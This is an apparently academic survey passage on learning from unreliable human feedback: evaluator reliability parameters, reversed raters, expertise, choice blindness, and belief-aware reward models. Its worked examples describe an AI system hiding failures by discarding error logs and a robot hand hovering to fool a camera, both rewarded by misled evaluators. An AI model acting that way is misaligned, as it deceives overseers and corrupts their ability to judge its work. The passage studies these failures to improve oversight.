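To see how the β update works, suppose an evaluator judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 2, and chooses the better item nine times. The sum of d is 9 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 16. If β starts at 0.8, η is 1.6 and κ is 0.2075, so the new β is 16/(2 × 0.2075 × 40), or 0.96. Another round gives 1.03, and further rounds approach 1.10, the value given by Freedman and colleagues' formula for 10 per cent mistakes and a gap of 2. If the evaluator had chosen the better item only five times, the sum of d and the new β would both be zero. The published algorithm also pulls each β towards zero, most strongly for evaluators who have made few comparisons.

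Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm can settle on a combination that is not the best. Shejole and colleagues prove that each update comes close to its own optimum when the values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This guarantee is narrow, because with values that close, even their ideal evaluator, with a β of 1, would choose the best item over the worst only 55 per cent of the time.

The method was tested on two datasets collected from paid online workers. In one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements about which of two faces was older, and the true ages were known. Estimating reliability raised the proportion of pairs in the correct order from 79.01 to 79.21 per cent. In the other, 624 people compared the difficulty of reading passages, and the proportion rose from 68.04 to 69.59 per cent. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed people who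 failed on pairs with large age differences.

Reliability estimates helped more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As spammers rose to 44 per cent of workers, the methods that ignored reliability got substantially worse, while those with a β for each worker held up best. In other simulations, where no workers gave reversed answers and each person made only a few comparisons, the simpler methods did better because there was too little data to estimate the extra parameters.

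A low β also describes guessing imperfectly, because it implies that mistakes disappear when the gap between the answers is large. Someone who can't check a dose may miss a tenfold error as easily as a small one. The previous section's evaluators, who guessed on 30 per cent of comparisons, chose the better answer 78 per cent of the time, which a β of 0.58 reproduces. If the gap doubles, the β model predicts that they will be right 93 per cent of the time, but the real figure is only 84 per cent, because they still guess just as often.

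An older method, from *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen and colleagues, 2013), can represent this pattern exactly. It gives each evaluator a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what the values imply. A probability of 15 per cent is equivalent to guessing on 30 per cent of comparisons. In tests by Shejole and colleagues, the older method scored 70.02 per cent on reading difficulty, slightly ahead of their own method, and was slightly behind it on faces.

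### Reversed evaluators and the missing sign

An evaluator may also be consistently wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions and marked the worse item each time. Their judgements would be useful if the learner knew to reverse them, which is what a negative β does. But the learner can't tell from the data alone which evaluators are reversed. An evaluator with a β of 1 and a gap of 2 chooses the first item 88 per cent of the time, and so does one with a β of −1 and a gap of −2. Multiplying every value and every β by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so every solution has an opposite that fits the data equally well, and a system trained on the wrong one would pursue whatever people dislike.

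In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study this problem in reinforcement learning. They give each evaluator a trust value, which plays the role of β, and learn it alongside a neural network that scores behaviour. To choose between the mirror images, they start training with equal trust in everyone and a network that scores all behaviour the same. The first update is then roughly a vote count, so it moves the scores in the direction most evaluators favour. After that, evaluators who agree with the scores gain trust, while those who consistently oppose them end up with negative trust.

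The starting scores mattered a great deal. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each of three groups, once with the scores starting at zero and once with large random scores. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the final values were not inverted.

| Group of four evaluators | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
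| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried every mixture of reliable, guessing and reversed evaluators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method chose the right sign in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable evaluators outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and chose the wrong sign when reversed evaluators were in the majority. The method therefore measures agreement with the majority, which is the same as reliability only if most evaluators are right.

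With a reliable majority, the method also improved the trained behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. With three reliable evaluators and one reversed evaluator, the policy succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that treats all evaluators alike, stayed near zero. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, the method scored 533 with two reliable evaluators, two guessers and one reversed evaluator. Replacing the reversed evaluator with a third guesser lowered the score to 263, because the learner can recover information from consistent errors but not from random ones.

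All of these evaluators were simulated with the same choice formula that the method fits. Real people are unlikely to be so consistent. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an evaluator who reversed only some answers, the method mostly reduced that evaluator's weight and did not reverse their judgements. In the robot tasks, the evaluators judged separate sets of clips. The proof that the data determine the values and trust up to scale and sign requires some evaluators' sets to overlap, so it does not cover these tasks.

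### The expertise problem

A pharmacist evaluating a medical chatbot may be excellent at judging doses but no better than anyone else at judging legal advice. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) name the problem of learning from evaluators whose reliability depends on the question. They replace the single number β with a function β(A, B), which gives a separate reliability for each pair of behaviours an evaluator might compare.

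They tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by training simulated agents with four simulated evaluators, each a specialist in a different region of the task. In a walking task, the agent scored an average of 259 when a random evaluator answered each question and 890 when the best-qualified one did. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756. The walking result is clear, but the pole results varied so much over only five runs per condition (with standard deviations above 330) that chance could explain much of the difference. None of the four evaluators was reliable on some questions that fell between their specialties.

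Daniels-Koch and Freedman told the learner how expert each evaluator was on every question, so their experiment measures the value of knowing expertise but doesn't show how to estimate it. They report that preliminary attempts to estimate it were difficult. Czempin and colleagues later tried to do so in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025). According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin's team trained a reward network together with a β that could depend on context, but they assumed that no evaluator was reversed and used a trusted set of judgements to choose the final version of the model.

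Outside help of this kind seems unavoidable, because the scale problem gets worse as β becomes more flexible. If β can take any value for any pair, a weak preference fits a small difference in value just as well as it fits an evaluator who couldn't judge that pair.

Allowing one β per subject is more restrained, but comparisons within each subject still wouldn't correct the error in the previous section's chatbot example, where the learner undervalued a correct dose relative to a warm tone. The learner could double the value of a correct dose and halve everyone's β for doses without changing any prediction about dose comparisons, and the same is true of tone. These comparisons therefore show who knows most about doses, but not how much doses matter relative to tone.

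Comparisons in which one answer gives the correct dose and the other has a warmer tone would help only if the learner had an estimate of how reliably people weigh dose against tone. That estimate could come from anchor items or from data about each judgement, such as how long the evaluator took.

### Different values and low reliability

The main objection to reliability estimates is that the methods above assume everyone has the same values, so an evaluator whose values differ from the others' will look unreliable however careful they are.

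Suppose that most evaluators of a chatbot value accuracy at 2 and brevity at 1. Dana values accuracy just as much but prefers longer answers, so brevity is worth −1 to her. Her β is 1, like everyone else's. Half of her comparisons are between answers that differ only in accuracy, and she chooses the more accurate one 88 per cent of the time. The other half differ only in brevity, and she chooses the shorter one 27 per cent of the time.

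If the learner assumes that Dana shares the majority's values, the β that best fits her choices is about 0.45. It will then estimate that she is less than half as reliable as her colleagues and give her choices less weight on both accuracy and brevity, even though she judges accuracy as well as they do. The fit is also poor. The fitted model predicts that she will choose the accurate answer 71 per cent of the time and the shorter one 61 per cent.

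A learner that infers Dana's own values along with her reliability can predict both sets of choices correctly, but it can no longer determine how reliable she is. Values of 2 and −1 with a β of 1 predict the same choices as values of 4 and −2 with a β of 0.5, so she may care moderately and choose carefully, or care a great deal and choose carelessly. Without any assumption of shared values, the learner cannot compare one person's reliability with another's. A compromise would be to assume that people agree on some qualities, such as accuracy, and use those to measure reliability, while letting taste in length vary from person to person.

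The consequences are more serious for evaluators who disagree about everything the learner measures. Suppose that eight people prefer option A to option B with a gap of 2, and two people prefer B just as strongly. A then wins 73 per cent of comparisons. A learner that treats everyone alike infers a gap of about 1, which reflects some of the opposition. A learner that fits a β for each person gives the two dissenters a β of −1 and infers a gap of 2. This counts their votes for B as votes for A, so the estimate is the same as if the group had been unanimous.

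The experiments by Shejole and colleagues and by Hosseini and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because the simulated evaluators shared one set of values by design and the people who compared faces were answering a question with a correct answer. Freedman and colleagues also assume shared values, but warn that estimated reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system that used biased estimates to choose whom to ask might then consult some groups too rarely. Freedman and colleagues suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on how often the system consults each group.

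Repeating questions can help distinguish carelessness from a difference in values. A person who guesses will often change their answer when the same pair comes up again, while a person with a firm minority taste will usually repeat it. But someone with a firm misunderstanding will repeat their answer too, so we can't tell from consistency alone whether a stable disagreement comes from values or ignorance.

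### Careful evaluators with a shared blind spot

Even a careful evaluator can make the robot-hand error. Someone watching through the single camera might choose a real grasp over an obvious miss 95 per cent of the time, and choose the hovering hand over an obvious miss just as often. The β model fits these choices perfectly with a high β and equal values for hovering and grasping.

No other value of β would correct this. Lowering it changes the estimated gaps for real and fake grasps by the same factor, and making it negative reverses both. One number per evaluator can describe how closely their choices follow apparent values, but here the evaluator was mistaken about what had happened.

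Comparing evaluators can make the estimate worse. Suppose a tenth person joins the nine from the previous section, whose shared camera misled them on 30 per cent of attempts. The tenth person uses a different camera and judges every attempt correctly. Because the nine always agree, Dawid and Skene's method treats their answers as true and estimates that they never make mistakes. It estimates the tenth person's accuracy at 70 per cent and gives almost no weight to the only correct judgements of the misleading attempts.

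## Estimating how informed a single judgement was

A record of which camera each person watched would have shown why the tenth evaluator disagreed with the other nine. A reliability score such as β can't use this record, because it averages over everything a person has judged. Someone who understands half of what they see and guesses about the rest gets a middling score, and the learner applies that score to both their sound judgements and their guesses. The learner needs evidence about the circumstances of each judgement, as well as about the person, to tell the two apart.

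### A two-state model

Suppose an evaluator watches a robot hand try to grasp a ball, then approves or rejects the attempt. When informed, the evaluator approves 95 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. When uninformed, the evaluator approves 80 per cent of both, because most attempts look fine to them. Successes and failures are equally likely beforehand.

Let q be the learner's estimate, before it sees the verdict, of the probability that the evaluator was informed. A success then wins approval with probability 0.95q + 0.80(1 − q), and a failure with probability 0.05q + 0.80(1 − q). Bayes' rule gives

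P(success | approval) = (0.80 + 0.15q) / (1.60 − 0.60q)

An approval makes success 95 per cent likely if the evaluator was certainly informed, and leaves it at 50 per cent if the evaluator was certainly uninformed. If the evaluator was equally likely to be informed or uninformed, the probability of success after an approval is 0.875/1.30, or 67 per cent.

The 67 is below 72.5, the midpoint between 95 and 50, because an approval is evidence that the evaluator was uninformed. Informed evaluators approve half of all attempts and uninformed ones approve 80 per cent, so an approval lowers the chance that this evaluator was informed from 0.50 to 0.38. A rejection raises it to 0.71, so the learner should put more trust in this evaluator's rejections than in the approvals.

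Now let the evaluator answer a check question, such as which of two objects is nearer the camera. Informed evaluators get it right 90 per cent of the time and uninformed ones 50 per cent. If an evaluator of even odds answers correctly,

q = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

and an approval now makes success 74 per cent likely.

| What the learner knows about the evaluator | q | Chance of success after approval | Chance of success after rejection |
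|---|---|---|---|
| Surely informed | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Even odds, then a correct answer | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Even odds, no check question | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Even odds, then a wrong answer | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Surely uninformed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One correct answer moves the estimate only a little, because half of the uninformed evaluators would have guessed it. Three correct answers would raise both q and the chance of success after an approval to 0.85, if a lucky guess on one question doesn't make a lucky guess on the next more likely.

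The same reasoning can repair the medical chatbot from earlier, whose evaluators guessed on 60 per cent of the dose comparisons and so chose the correct dose only 66 per cent of the time. A learner that knew the rate of guessing could solve

0.66 = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × 0.5

and find that informed evaluators prefer the correct dose 90 per cent of the time. That restores the true gap of 2.20, twice the gap for a warm tone. The correction is sensitive to error, though. If the learner thought that evaluators guessed on 50 per cent of dose comparisons, it would infer a gap of 1.52, and if it thought 64 per cent, a gap of 2.83. The rates themselves have to come from outside the verdicts, for example from anchor items.

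### Judging a teacher by what the teacher knew

People make similar allowances for one another. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues studied how adults rate a teacher who leaves something out. Participants saw a cartoon in which Paul explores a gadget with four buttons. Two of its functions are useful (reporting the time and the weather) and two are not (saying hello and beeping). Paul discovers one, two or all four functions, then shows some or all of them to Laura. The 15 conditions varied how many functions he knew, how many he taught and how useful they were. In total, 1,024 people rated his teaching on a seven-point scale.

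In their model, a teacher who knows the functions f chooses a set of demonstrations d with probability proportional to

exp(α × U(d) − C(d))

where U(d) is the total value of the functions shown, C(d) is the number shown, and α is the teacher's quality. A teacher with an α of zero cares only about saving effort. An observer who knows f can run this backwards with Bayes' rule and estimate α from what the teacher did.

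What a demonstration tells us about Paul as a teacher depends on what he knew. Suppose the beep is worth 1 and the weather report 4, and Paul shows only the beep. If the beep was all he knew, a good teacher (α = 1) would show it 50 per cent of the time and an indifferent one (α = 0) 27 per cent, so the demonstration is slight evidence that he is a good teacher. If he also knew about the weather report, a good teacher would show only the beep 2 per cent of the time and an indifferent one 20 per cent, so the same demonstration is strong evidence against it.

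The participants' ratings followed this pattern. When Paul taught two functions, people rated him higher if those were all he knew than if he knew all four. The usefulness of those two functions affected his rating only when he had held others back. Ignorance only partly excused him, since he scored lower when he taught the only function he knew than when he taught the only two he knew. The model's predictions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in average ratings across conditions, although Bass and colleagues had fitted two of its parameters to the same averages.

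The participants had an advantage over a learner in AI training, because the cartoon showed them exactly what Paul knew. Without that, a lone beep could mean that he was ignorant or that he didn't care. Bass and colleagues built on models by Shafto and colleagues that assumed fully knowledgeable teachers. In separate work on epistemic trust (trust in someone as a source of information), Shafto and colleagues modelled learners who infer an informant's knowledge and helpfulness together. Developers usually assume that an evaluator is helpful, which makes the inference easier but means that a careless evaluator will look like an ignorant one.

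### What can be recorded with a judgement

A learner doesn't see its evaluators find things out, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Such evidence is useful to the extent that it differs between informed and uninformed evaluators. A correct answer to the check question above multiplies the odds that the evaluator was informed by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A question that everyone answers correctly leaves the odds unchanged, however relevant it seems.

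The software can save exactly what it displayed. This record is the best protection against a shared blind spot, because it would show that there was only one camera even if every evaluator agreed. Lang and colleagues' analysis of evaluators who see only part of what happened also depends on knowing which part they saw. But a display log records what was available, and people don't take in all of it. If the screen displayed a 5,000-token passage, the log can't show whether the evaluator reached the paragraph that mattered.

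A very short response time can show that an evaluator was uninformed, since nobody can absorb a ten-minute passage in five seconds. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used people with limited time to simulate unreliable comparisons. Once evaluators have had enough time to read the material, response time is hard to interpret, because a long pause may mean careful study, confusion or an interruption. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but misjudged more of them, so a learner that treated extra time as a sign of knowledge would have given more weight to the less accurate judgements.

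Check questions are more direct. Bass and colleagues asked participants which functions Paul had discovered and which he had taught. They excluded 462 people, about 30 per cent of participants, because of their answers, even though the cartoon was short and simple. However, these questions test only whether someone followed the story, and an evaluator could correctly answer questions about every line of a proof and still miss the flaw in it.

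Asking a question can also change the judgement. Bass and colleagues asked for the same overall rating at the start and end of the questionnaire, with questions about Paul's knowledge and intentions in between. Paul's rating rose by 0.77 points on the seven-point scale when he had known one function and taught it, and fell by 0.12 when he had known all four and taught one. The questions seem to have prompted people to consider what Paul knew. Developers might therefore put check questions before the verdict to get better judgements, but should put them after it to measure how informed people ordinarily are.

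Stated confidence has the same weakness as the "can't tell" button in the 2017 experiments, because it reflects only the gaps evaluators know about. Reported doubt is therefore more informative than reported certainty.

The software can also show the same item twice. In the two-state model, an informed evaluator who judges afresh each time gives the same verdict twice in 90.5 per cent of cases, and an uninformed one in 68 per cent. A changed verdict therefore cuts the odds that the evaluator was informed by more than two thirds, while a repeated verdict raises them by only a third. Repeats can't detect an evaluator who misunderstands the item the same way both times, and if they come too soon, the evaluator may simply remember the first verdict. The two ratings of Paul correlated at 0.83, but participants gave them minutes apart and may have remembered their first number.

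An evaluator in a hurry will spend little time on an item, fail its check question and perhaps report low confidence, all for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios for these signals as if the signals were independent would count that haste three times.

### Choice blindness

Developers sometimes ask evaluators to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far a specific, sensible explanation can be trusted as a sign that the evaluator knew what they were judging. The study used choice blindness, a technique from psychology in which an experimenter secretly replaces the thing a person chose and checks whether they noticed.

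Wu recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of Anthropic's preference data. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer the participant had chosen and asked for their reasons. On four of those ten, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that called it the participant's choice. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory.

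Participants did not notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Their reasons for answers they had rejected were as long as their reasons for answers they had chosen, and took as long to write. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

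"Unnoticed" is somewhat too strong. Language models coded the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had picked, and paid workers may well notice something odd without mentioning it. Four in ten participants showed some awareness, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards even though they had never objected to a swap. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the swapped-in answer.

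The finding also concerns what people can report after choosing, and the choice itself may have been well informed. A participant could have compared two unfamiliar answers carefully and then forgotten which was which. Wu treats undetected swaps as corrupted training data, but in ordinary annotation the software saves the choice and nobody swaps it. Still, people can write a fluent, detailed justification for a judgement they never made, so such a justification is weak evidence of what they knew when they made a real one.

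Language models that act as judges have a related weakness. Wu told fifteen models, without any pressure, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but this sometimes depended on seeing their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent.

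To measure how much harm wrong labels do, Wu then reversed the recorded preference in 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the results and tested them on unaltered pairs. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Wu estimated from a fitted curve that this margin halves when 16.3 per cent of labels are reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6 per cent are reversed for one with 2 billion.

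The smaller model's result fits the earlier arithmetic on guessing. Reversing 16.3 per cent of labels changes the preference rates as much as guessing on about a third of comparisons would. Guessing on slightly fewer comparisons than that nearly halved the value gap.

Accuracy, the proportion of test pairs that a model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed. Random reversals, like guesses, shrink the gaps between answers long before they change their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who monitored accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the damage.

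The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its preference on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the reversed pairs had the largest margins. Judgements may also be least stable on close pairs. Wu's evidence for this comes from the language-model judges, which accepted false claims more readily when their original preference was weak.

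In a last experiment, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected answers. When half of a model's training labels had been reversed, its selections were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of answers increased. Wu found statistical tests that detect even 10 per cent corruption, but they require either several trained models or a clean set of labels for comparison.

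### Reliability-aware training

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) build the quality of individual judgements into training. They observe that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is true. They attribute much of this to evaluators who lack the knowledge or resources to judge. They therefore adjust the Boltzmann choice model for how closely they expect an evaluator's feedback to match that person's real values. In a setting where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

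A learner should move in this direction in the medical chatbot example. But discounting judgements about facts raises the inferred value of facts even if the discount is the wrong size, as the gaps of 1.52 and 2.83 showed. A higher value on accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the learner estimated the evaluators' knowledge correctly. Checking that would require comparing the learner's inferences with what better-informed evaluators prefer.

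*RE-PO* (2025) uses no outside estimate of what evaluators know. It treats the correctness of each recorded preference as unknown, estimates the probability that the label is right, and gives doubtful labels less weight in training. In a calculation of this kind, the model's own current opinion acts as evidence about the evaluator. Suppose that evaluators are right 80 per cent of the time and that the model is 90 per cent sure that answer B is better. If an evaluator chooses A, the probability that the label is correct is

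(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

Giving a judgement less weight because it disagrees with the others would be sensible if the evaluator had made a mistake, but it would discount the best label in the dataset if the evaluator had noticed an error that everyone else missed.

When several people judge the same pair, the learner can use their disagreement instead. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first run a version of Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. This gives each evaluator a reliability score and each pair a probable true preference. They drop the probable ties and weight the remaining pairs by agreement. If P is the share of the votes for one answer, with reliable evaluators' votes counting for more, the agreement score is

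s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The pair's weight in training is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where λ is a constant. With λ set to 1 and five equally reliable evaluators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 split 0.64 and a 3–2 split 0.51. A pair that split the evaluators almost evenly therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. When they added it to direct preference optimisation for a version of Llama 3, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, scores improved in 32 of 36 cases and fell slightly in the other four.

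MultiPref also records how confident people said they were, so self-reports could be tested directly. Removing the least confident judgements achieved about half the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, raising the score to 45.2 per cent, but slightly lowered the model's overall win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another automated benchmark. Stated confidence is evidently somewhat informative, though it can't reveal mistakes that people are unaware of.

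It is less clear that the reliability scores measure what evaluators know. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The method still helped, and they conclude that the positions capture real differences in how people judge. But the benefit might also come from dropping disputed pairs, since the method classed about 30 per cent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under simple voting. Removing the reliability step erased the gains, but that step also decides which pairs are ties, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

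Huang and colleagues also claim that their scores don't penalise people who judged harder pairs. The model estimates a person's error rates separately for each true answer, but it has no term for how hard a pair was, so the scores still seem to penalise these people. And because a pair's weight depends on agreement, a pair on which everyone makes the same mistake receives the maximum weight.

### Auditing the state of the raters

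Evaluators may also share a condition that changes over time, such as exhaustion at the end of a long shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They define a rater's state as the person's mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions while judging. Lost attention makes a judgement less informed. A change of mood need not, because a distressed rater may know every relevant fact and still prefer a different answer than they would on a better day.

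Their arithmetic resembles the two-state model, except that the altered state pushes judgements in one direction. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in that state, and that state changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ, the recorded preference rate shifts by f × δ. With f at 20 per cent and δ at 15 points, an even preference becomes 53 to 47, which the learner fits as a value gap of 0.12. Policy training can enlarge the effect. With a penalty of strength 0.1 for departing from the starting policy, the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3.

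More raters would not remove the shift, and they may add less precision than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, as nobody has measured the correlation among raters of chatbot answers.

The hypothesis has little direct support so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot answers, but public sources rarely show whether they do.

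An audit would need records that developers seldom release. A typical dataset contains the prompts, answers and preferences, often with timestamps and sometimes with a code for each rater. It usually doesn't record the rater's state, what they had seen earlier, how long they had been working, or what breaks and support they had. Logs of how the company assigned tasks are often missing too.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose some substitutes. Timestamps show the length of a session and the gaps between judgements, and the share of disturbing prompts in a recent batch roughly measures exposure. The hypothesis is supported if preferences drift in step with these measures during sessions, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, and weakened if preferences stay stable.

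The planned pilot study would examine only the outputs of public models, so it can't test the raters directly. It would give three successive versions of the same model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how often the answers offer validation. A difference between the versions could come from their training data or objectives as easily as from tired or distressed raters. To separate these causes, researchers would need either the companies' records or an experiment that puts some raters under stress, which would require ethical review.

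## Modelling what the evaluator believed had happened

Giving less weight to a poorly informed judgement discards information. A learner with a model of what the evaluator believed had happened could instead keep the approval of the hovering robot hand at full weight and treat it as approval of grasping.

Lang and colleagues worked out the first version of this idea in 2024. Their model describes the evaluator's beliefs about the whole course of events, and they tried it in four small simulations. A year later, Lang and Forré instead modelled the evaluator's beliefs about particular features of the behaviour. They proved theorems about this version and suggested a way to build it, but ran no experiments.

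### The belief matrix

In the earlier CUDA example, a log that shows a CUDA failure has only one explanation. If the log shows only the graphics driver, the evaluator may believe that the assistant stopped there, or that it tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error message.

Lang and colleagues collect such beliefs in a table called the belief matrix, B. Each row is something the evaluator might observe, and each column is a complete history of what the assistant did. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to the column's history after seeing the row's observation, so every row adds up to 1. Here is part of the matrix for an evaluator who thinks half of all quiet logs hide a failure, and who can't tell from a success message whether the assistant would have discarded an error.

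| After the driver, the log shows | Stopped | Concealed failure | Logged failure | Success, errors logged | Success, errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a CUDA failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a CUDA success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The evaluator's expected return for a log is the average of the returns in its row, weighted by these probabilities. With the earlier values of 1 for stopping, −5 for a concealed failure and −4 for a logged one, the expected return is −2 for the quiet log and −4 for the log with the failure. Lang and colleagues use these averages in the Boltzmann choice model in place of the true returns.

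With β set to 1, the evaluator prefers the quiet log 88 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 2 in value. An ordinary learner attributes this gap to what really happened. If the assistant had concealed a failure, the learner concludes that concealing is worth 2 more than logging, although the evaluator would value it at 1 less. A belief-aware learner, which has B, infers from the same choices only that the average value of stopping and concealing a failure is 2 more than the value of a logged failure.

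If the evaluator sees everything, each row has a 1 under the true history and zeros elsewhere, so the averages are the true returns.

The theory doesn't require the entries of B to be accurate or even reasonable. An ideal reasoner would derive them from beliefs about how assistants usually behave. Suppose the evaluator expects half of all assistants to stop after the driver, a quarter to try CUDA openly and a quarter to try it with errors discarded, and expects half of all CUDA installations to fail. The probability of a concealed failure is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A quiet log results from either stopping or a concealed failure, so the probability that it follows a concealed failure is 0.125/(0.5 + 0.125), or 20 per cent. Someone with a worse opinion of assistants would interpret the same log differently. B therefore describes one person's beliefs at one time, and an evaluator who learns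 halfway through a project that assistants sometimes discard errors must be modelled with a new matrix.

### What the feedback leaves open

Even with the correct B and unlimited comparisons, a learner can't always recover the evaluator's values. The choice probabilities depend on the returns only through the average in each row, so different returns with the same averages produce the same probabilities.

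Theorem 5.2 identifies exactly which return functions remain possible. A return function G̃ fits the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function, c is a constant and G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ. The first part, ker B, is the kernel of B. It contains every change to the returns that averages to zero in each row, and so has no effect on how anything looks to the evaluator.

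For the second part, Lang and colleagues assume that each state of the environment has a reward and that the return of a history is the sum of the rewards along the way. Γ turns these rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions it can produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to the constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

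In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors, and both successes are worth 11. The evaluator considers them equally likely, so the feedback on that log reflects only the average of their values. The learner could therefore value the success with errors discarded at 12 and the open success at 10, because the average would still be 11. When the installation works half the time, an open attempt is truly worth 3.5 and an attempt with errors discarded is worth 3. Under the altered values these figures swap, and the learner trains the assistant to discard errors even though its model of the evaluator is perfect. The feedback does not limit the size of this shift.

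It might seem that any two histories with the same log must cause this problem, but the Python and NumPy example shows otherwise. There, a silent success leaves the same log as no attempt. Let v be the value of installing Python and stopping. A failed NumPy installation is worth 1 less than not trying, and a silent success is worth 5 more. The learner can work all of this out in three steps:

1. It compares an empty log with one that shows only a failed NumPy installation, and learns that a failure costs 1.
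2. It looks at how the evaluator judges a log in which Python succeeds and NumPy visibly fails. This log is worth v − 1, so adding back the cost of the failure gives v.
3. It looks at the quiet log. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that silence means success values this log at v + 4.5. If x is the value of a silent success, then 0.9x + 0.1v = v + 4.5, which gives x = v + 5.

This works because rewards add up, so the learner can measure how much a failure lowers the total reward in one history and use that amount in another. The restriction to im Γ makes this possible. The same calculation fails at the first step for CUDA, because an empty log there could also mean that an attempt failed.

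### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues tested the belief-aware learner on both installation examples with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the exact matrix B and the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of histories, which eliminated sampling error and uncertainty about the evaluator. The learner fitted a reward to every state using the choice formula with B included, and a standard algorithm then calculated the best policy for those rewards. The ordinary learner used the same procedure without B. Each learner reached the same policy in all ten of its runs.

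| Setting | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Ordinary learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure it hides a failure | discards errors | discards errors | tries openly |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure it hides a failure | tries openly | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% sure NumPy is installed | skips NumPy | installs it quietly | installs it quietly |
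| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% sure NumPy is installed | prints the long log | installs it quietly | installs it quietly |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the ordinary learner found it in none. Theorem 5.2 predicts the two NumPy results, because the ambiguity in those settings is zero. The belief-aware learner's failure in the first CUDA setting is also consistent with the theorem, since the feedback can't show that success with errors discarded is worth no more than open success.

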